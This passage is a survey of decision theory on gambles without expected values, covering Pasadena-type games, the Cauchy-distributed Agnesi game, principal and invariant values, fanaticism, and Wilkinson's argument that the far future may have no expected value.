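Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, proved that some games very like Pasadena have no weak expectation, finite or infinite. One of them, the Arroyo game, pays 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Multiplying these gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., exactly the Pasadena series. But the chance of a payoff larger than n in size is 1/n, so the product in step 1 is always 1. However large n is, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of n plays pays more than n in size, which moves the average by more than 1. Bartha proposes a theory of relative utilities for comparing gambles that have no well-defined values of their own.

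The Agnesi game is the cleanest case. Alexander (2012), in *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi*, brought it into the debate, and its name comes from a curve associated with the eighteenth-century mathematician Maria Agnesi. The game can pay any number v, with probability density

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²)).

Statisticians call this the Cauchy distribution. It is symmetric around 0, and half the time the payoff is more than 1 away from 0. The average of any number of independent plays has the same distribution as one play, so after a million plays, the average still has a 50% chance of being more than 1 away from 0. Step 2 would give 0, because the wins and losses up to any size cancel, but the game fails step 1, where the product approaches 2/π, or about 0.64.

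### Principal values

One response is to drop step 1 and value a gamble by the number that step 2 produces, called its principal value. Easwaran considers this proposal in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014). Every gamble with a finite weak expectation keeps that value, and the Agnesi game is now worth 0 and the Arroyo game ln 2.

Adding a constant to every payoff can leave a gamble without a principal value, even if it had one before. This violates a requirement of Easwaran's, quoted by Goodsell, that the gamble's value should change by the same constant, since a scale of value has no natural zero. The Symmetric St Petersburg game, which Vallentyne and Lauwers describe, is an example. It wins or loses 4 with probability 1/4 each, 8 with probability 1/8 each, and so on, and its principal value is 0. If we add 1 to every payoff, the value should become 1. But a cutoff at 1,024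 includes the loss of 1,023 and excludes the win of 1,025, which gives an expected value of about 0. A cutoff at 1,025 includes both and gives about 1. The same thing happens around every larger power of 2, so the shifted game has no principal value.

A stability condition excludes such cases by accepting a principal value only if adding any constant to every payoff changes the value by that constant. The Agnesi game meets this condition because such a shift changes which payoffs fall inside the cutoff only in two narrow strips, and these have too little probability to affect the value.

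Even a stable principal value needs a new justification. The average payoff of the Agnesi game does not converge to 0 over repeated plays, so someone who keeps paying slightly more than 0 to play is neither certain nor very likely to end up behind. The long-run argument for weak expectations therefore does not support principal values. Sprenger and Heesen note that Easwaran did not give a final verdict on weak expectations themselves. Symmetry is a more promising defence of principal values, at least for the Agnesi game, since swapping its wins and losses leaves it unchanged.

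### Averaging the difference

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine the two 2008 proposals by taking the weak expectation of the state-by-state difference between two gambles. To compare the Pasadena game with a sure 0.5, we subtract 0.5 from each of its payoffs:

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 |
| Sure payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 1.5 | −2.5 | 13/6 | −4.5 |

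The positive and negative differences between the Pasadena game's payoffs and a sure 0.5 both have infinite sums, so Colyvan's own method gives no answer. But over many plays, the average difference is exactly 0.5 less than the Pasadena game's average payoff. The difference therefore has a weak expectation of ln 2 − 0.5, or about 0.19, and the Pasadena game is better than the sure 0.5 by that amount.

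The combination also ranks gambles that neither proposal can rank alone. Suppose a game pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff on the same coin tosses, so that it pays 4, 2, 32/3, 12 and so on. Weak expectations alone can't rank this game against the St Petersburg game, because both have infinite weak expectations. Relative expectation theory alone can't either, because the difference between their payoffs is the Pasadena game, which has no expected value. But the Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, so the combination ranks the new game as better by ln 2. It also ranks two Pasadena games on separate coins as equal, which Colyvan's method could not do.

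If the average difference never settles but very probably stays within some range, Vallentyne and Lauwers use the range. For example, they change the signs of Pasadena's payoffs so that the running total keeps moving between 0 and 1. The resulting game is worth somewhere from 0 to 1, so it is worse than a sure 2 and better than a sure −1.

Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively add that there is nothing more to know. If the long-run average of the difference between two gambles has no limits in either direction, neither gamble is better and they are not equal either. Double or nothing on a St Petersburg prize and its mirror image have the same chances of the same payoffs, but the difference between them is the Symmetric St Petersburg game, whose average has no limits in either direction. Vallentyne and Lauwers conclude that the two bets are incomparable, and so reject stochastic equivalence.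 On their view, Petrograd is not better than St Petersburg when the games use separate coins, even though Petrograd stochastically dominates St Petersburg. They also partly disagree about the foundations, since Vallentyne finds finite weak expectations compelling in general, while Lauwers accepts them only for gambles that take place in a single stage.

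## Applying the methods to tiny probabilities and the long-term future

Colyvan's and Easwaran's methods both agree with expected value whenever a gamble has a finite one, so they share its most disputed consequence, fanaticism: for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some greater good that is better to have at that probability. Compare a sure payoff of v with a chance ε of winning V and nothing otherwise. The relative expectation of the risky option over the sure one is εV − v, which is positive when V is larger than v/ε. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more than a billion lives ranks above saving one life for certain.

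### The argument over fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defence of Fanaticism*, argues for fanaticism without assuming expected value theory. In the main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which would certainly prevent one death, or to research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of making endless happy lives possible in the distant future. Many people would choose the malaria charity. Wilkinson argues that any theory that always supports such choices has worse implications than fanaticism does.

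One argument starts from the judgment that saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain. It seems just as reasonable to keep reducing the probability by the same proportion, each time in return for vastly more lives. After about 21 million steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a billion. Each gamble is better than the one before, so the last is better than the first. You could reply that below some probability, no increase in the number of lives makes up for a further reduction, and Wilkinson admits that accepting such a threshold may be only a minor drawback.

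The stronger arguments concern events the choice does not affect. If you rank options by the total value of the world, that total includes ancient Egypt, and you don't know exactly how good life there was. Suppose your uncertainty about it follows an Agnesi distribution, scaled so that typical values are around v/ε, or a billion lives in the example above. When we add this uncertain value to both options, the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one if V is large enough. Opponents of fanaticism who accept dominance must therefore let their uncertainty about Egypt decide where they donate. Christian Tarsney's *Expected Value, to a Point* (2025) uses the same effect to defend expected value in ordinary decisions. For any given amount of background uncertainty, however, the risky option no longer dominates once its probability of paying off is small enough.

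In Wilkinson's last version, the uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley, and years of research could remove it. The opponents must think the risky option better now, even though they know they would no longer think so whatever the research found. This violates a reflection principle: you should not judge one option better today if, whatever you learned, you would no longer judge it better.

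Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general form of this principle is inconsistent with fanaticism. Given a Petrograd ticket and a St Petersburg ticket on a separate coin, someone who ranks gambles by expected value will prefer the St Petersburg ticket whatever Petrograd turns out to pay, just as Lin kept her unplayed ticket. The reflection principle then implies that Petrograd is not better now, even though it stochastically dominates St Petersburg. Fanatics who don't rank gambles by expected value face the same problem when the prizes grow fast enough.

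Russell finds a similar conflict in an argument by Nicholas Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which relies on separability, the principle that the best option does not depend on what happens in distant places and times. Restricted versions of both principles support fanaticism if we strengthen the other assumptions, but Russell calls all the consistent views "very strange". This seems to greatly weaken the Indus Valley argument, because fanatics also have to make choices they know they will regret.

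Wilkinson's paper does not discuss Colyvan's method and cites Easwaran only in support of stochastic dominance. Russell's abstract mentions neither Colyvan's method nor Easwaran. But Colyvan's original method bears on the Egypt argument. Egypt is the same in both options, so it cancels when we subtract state by state, leaving εV − v whatever anyone believes about Egypt.

A more practical worry is that people estimate tiny probabilities badly. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) gives an example in which strangers offer Pascal a vast reward in exchange for his wallet. Half of these strangers are honest with probability 10^−16 and half with probability 10^−20, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Each offer has an expected value of 1.5 wallets by Pascal's estimate. But the average probability of honesty is about 5 × 10^−17 whatever he guesses, so an offer from someone who seems more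 honest is worth only 0.75 wallets, while an offer from someone who seems less honest is worth about 7,500. Allowing for error changes which offers Pascal should accept, but he should still accept an offer if the reward is large enough.

### A future with no expected value

The background value in the Egypt argument has no expected value, since it follows an Agnesi distribution. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the total value of the real future may have no expected value either. The argument assumes an ethics that is impartial (a life counts equally whenever and wherever someone lives it), additive (only the total matters) and risk-neutral (expected value ranks the options). Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2025) is the best-known argument from such premises for improving the far future.

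Wilkinson models life after some distant date as a set of settlements so isolated that no disaster can spread between them. From time to time, a settlement founds another or dies out. Total value is proportional to the settlements' combined lifespan in years, and a fair coin flip determines whether those years are good or bad.

Suppose that founding and dying out are equally likely. The number of settlements then goes up or down by one like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, and life ends when it reaches zero. Starting from one settlement, the chance of lasting more than 100 such changes is about 8%, and the chance of lasting more than 10,000 is about 0.8%. A hundred times as many changes cuts the chance only tenfold. When there are more settlements, changes come faster, so each change corresponds on average to the same number of settlement-years. The chance of a total above v therefore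 falls off as 1/√v, and the density as |v|^(−3/2). Wilkinson replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one that has the same tails, the Aquila game:

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^(3/2)), with a and b positive.

For large v, the payoff times its density is about a/√v, so its integral is infinite over the positive payoffs and, likewise, negative infinity over the negative ones. The game therefore has no expected value.

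Wilkinson assumes only that settlements multiply at least as fast as they die out, but the formula for the process gives these tails only if the two rates are exactly equal. If settlements die out faster than they multiply, very large totals become exponentially rare and the expected value is finite. If they multiply faster, they may never die out, in which case the total is infinite. Wilkinson sets that case aside. The argument does not need exact equality, however. If we spread our credence smoothly over rates close to equality, the tails of the finite outcomes fall off as 1/v², like those of the Agnesi game, and there is still no expected value.

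One objection is that growth cannot continue forever. In Wilkinson's model, the accelerating expansion of the universe isolates the settlements by carrying galaxies apart. The same expansion eventually puts every new galaxy out of reach, so the settlements would need another way to keep multiplying forever, such as creating new universes, which Wilkinson considers a live possibility in physics. Another objection is that some exotic physical event could destroy every settlement at once.

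Wilkinson replies that we don't know that growth must stop or that such an event is possible, and that any non-zero credence in the model is enough. A one-in-a-million chance of the Aquila game divides *a* by a million but leaves the shape of the tails unchanged. However, Wilkinson doubts that we must give the Pasadena game a positive probability, and a sceptic could say the same about settlements that multiply without limit. The Aquila game does have a physical scenario to support it, but that scenario is speculative, and the whole practical problem depends on it.

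A third objection is that good and bad futures are unlikely to be equally probable. Wilkinson accepts this and uses a skewed Aquila game, which replaces the weight a with a₁ for positive values and a₂ for negative ones. If good futures are more likely, a₁ is larger than a₂.

### Five decisions

Wilkinson tests each theory on five simplified decisions. In each, the Aquila game or its skewed version represents the far future.

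| Decision | Example | How the options differ | Relative expectation | Weak expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Choosing a breakfast cereal | Not at all | Equal | No answer |
| Improving the present | Saving a child | One adds s to every outcome | Saving is better | No answer |
| Improving the future | Campaigning for better institutions | One has a higher a₁/a₂ | Campaigning is better | No answer |
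| Reducing extinction risk | Preventing a catastrophe | Survival has chance p instead of a lower q; extinction pays 0 | No answer | No answer |
| All at once | Preventing pandemics | Any mixture of the above | No answer | No answer |

Weak expectations fail because the long-run average never settles. In n plays of the symmetric game, the expected number of payoffs larger than n is about 4a√n, which grows without limit. The average of n plays is roughly n times as spread out as a single play, which is more than in the Agnesi game.

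Relative expectation theory, in the form that matches payoffs by quantile, settles the first three decisions because one option is not behind at any quantile. In the third, that option's total lead is infinite, so the verdict needs Meacham's extension to infinite totals. The theory does not settle whether to raise the chance of survival, because doing so makes both very good and very bad futures more likely, and the area between the curves is then infinite on each side. Wilkinson says in a footnote that failing to rank the skewed options would violate stochastic dominance, but this seems to be a mistake, since neither option dominates the other.

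Together, the 2008 proposals can do slightly more than the table shows. If the far future turns out the same way whether or not you save the child, the difference in every state is exactly s. Colyvan's original method then favours saving the child, and so does Vallentyne and Lauwers's combination of the two proposals, but neither helps with extinction.

### Invariant value

To settle the last two decisions, Wilkinson uses invariant value. We cut an equal slice of probability ε from the best and worst ends of a gamble, take the expected value of the rest, and let the slices shrink to nothing:

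IV(A) = lim (ε→0) ∫ from ε to 1−ε of v_A(P) dP.

The symmetric Aquila game is worth 0 on this definition, because its gains and losses cancel at every step. A skewed game has no finite invariant value, so Wilkinson compares two gambles by trimming the difference between them:

IV*(A, B) = lim (ε→0) ∫ from ε to 1−ε of [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP.

Option A is better if the limit is positive, including if it is infinite. For extinction risk, we can work out the limit in four steps:

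1. If life survives with chance p, the chance of a payoff above a large v is about 2pa₁/√v.
2. Setting this chance equal to x and solving for v shows that the payoff with only a chance x of anything better is about 4p²a₁²/x².
3. Adding up these payoffs from x = ε inwards gives about 4p²a₁²/ε. The losses at the other end give about −4p²a₂²/ε.
4. Subtracting the same amounts for survival chance q leaves a difference of about 4(p² − q²)(a₁² − a₂²)/ε.

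This term grows without limit as ε shrinks, while the omitted terms stay finite. If good futures are more likely, any increase in the chance of survival therefore beats any finite present benefit. Suppose a₁ is 0.6, a₂ is 0.4, and an intervention raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.500001. The difference is about 0.0000008/ε, which exceeds a present benefit of a million units once ε is below about one in a trillion. If a₁ is 0.4 and a₂ is 0.6, the intervention is infinitely bad instead.

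Improving the future is also infinitely better than any finite present benefit. When an option combines all these effects, its ranking depends on p²(a₁² − a₂²), and present benefits only break ties.

### Does this support longtermism?

Longtermism is the view that, in many important decisions, the best options are those that most improve the far future. In the 2022 working paper, Wilkinson presents the infinite verdict as support for an even stronger form of longtermism. The published version is more cautious. It calls the verdict surprising and notes that a different model might remove it. In both versions, Wilkinson argues that the verdict is not peculiar to invariant value, since a risk-neutral theory should already rank the St Petersburg game above every finite payoff.

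But the verdict goes far beyond what most longtermists believe. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the far future usually outweighs the present because it is so large, and they count fanaticism among the strongest objections to their view. On Wilkinson's model, the present could never outweigh even the slightest change in humanity's chance of survival. Saving a child probably changes that chance by a minute amount, up or down. That change would determine whether to save the child, and the child's own life would matter only if the effects on the future cancelled exactly.

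The verdict is also extremely sensitive to the balance of good and bad futures. If good futures have 50.1% of the weight in the tails, preventing extinction is infinitely good, but if they have 49.9%, it is infinitely bad. Nobody can estimate this balance so precisely. One could accept these consequences of impartial, additive and risk-neutral ethics, but it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that one of the premises is wrong.

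### Which ends to trim

Wilkinson considers two objections to invariant value. One is that its relative form violates Independence. For example, invariant value ranks the symmetric Aquila game equal to a sure 0. But if each is mixed half and half with a game that has the same positive tail as Aquila and no losses, the trimmed value of the first mixture is about 3a²/ε and that of the second is about a²/ε, so the mixtures differ infinitely. Wilkinson replies that keeping Independence also has a drawback, by the theorem in *Flummoxing expectations*, but that does not make this failure any easier to accept.

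The other objection is that the choice of limit is arbitrary. Why trim both ends equally, instead of trimming one end twice as fast? Wilkinson answers that only equal trimming gives every symmetric gamble the value at its centre. This is a good reason to trim equal probabilities if we trim by probability at all, but we could also ignore payoffs above a certain size, as principal values do. That method values the symmetric Aquila game at 0 too, and it can give the opposite verdict when the game is skewed:

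| | Chance of survival | a₁ | a₂ | p(a₁ − a₂) | p²(a₁² − a₂²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.130 | 0.065 |

If we ignore futures above some size, each policy's expected value is proportional to p(a₁ − a₂). Policy B is therefore better at every cutoff, and its lead grows without limit as the cutoff rises. Invariant value ranks the policies by the last column, so Policy A comes out infinitely better. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to extend expected value, because Policy B would have the higher expected value if the future had any maximum size, however large.

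### Giving up risk neutrality

The main alternative is to let additional value count for less as totals become more extreme. Expected utility theory does this by applying a utility function to each total before taking the expectation. If utility changes slowly enough at both the positive and negative extremes, the Aquila game has a finite expected utility and all five decisions have an answer. A tiny increase in the chance of survival then adds only a tiny amount of expected utility, so a large enough present benefit can outweigh it.

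The published paper illustrates this with a square-root utility function, but the square root is not curved enough. It turns tails that fall off as |v|^(−3/2) into tails that fall off as 1/u², where u is utility. The Agnesi game has the same tails, so expected utility is still undefined. The 2022 version uses the fourth root, which gives tails of 4a/u³ and a finite expectation. In general, a power of v works here only if its exponent is less than 1/2.

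Even with the fourth root, utility has no upper limit, so fanaticism remains true, and the problem would return in a model of the future with heavier tails. Wilkinson thinks the realistic distribution probably has heavier tails than the Aquila game. Only a utility function with upper and lower limits avoids the problem in every such model, and it would also rule out fanaticism.

The drawback appears in ordinary decisions. If the world's total value is otherwise 0, the fourth root makes an even chance of 2 units only as good as a certain 1/8 of a unit. The ranking of two options can also depend on events that neither affects. With a background total of 0, a certain 1 unit is better than an even chance of 4, but with a background total of 1,000, the gamble is better. This is the Egypt problem again, except that facts about Egypt can now change what we should do even when they are settled.

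Wilkinson also objects that we should choose our attitude to risk by thinking about simple cases, rather than by looking for a curve that makes our actual prospects manageable. This is a fair criticism of adopting the fourth root merely because it works. It has less force against someone who already thinks that a one-in-a-trillion chance should not determine whether we save a child, since that is a judgement about a simple case.
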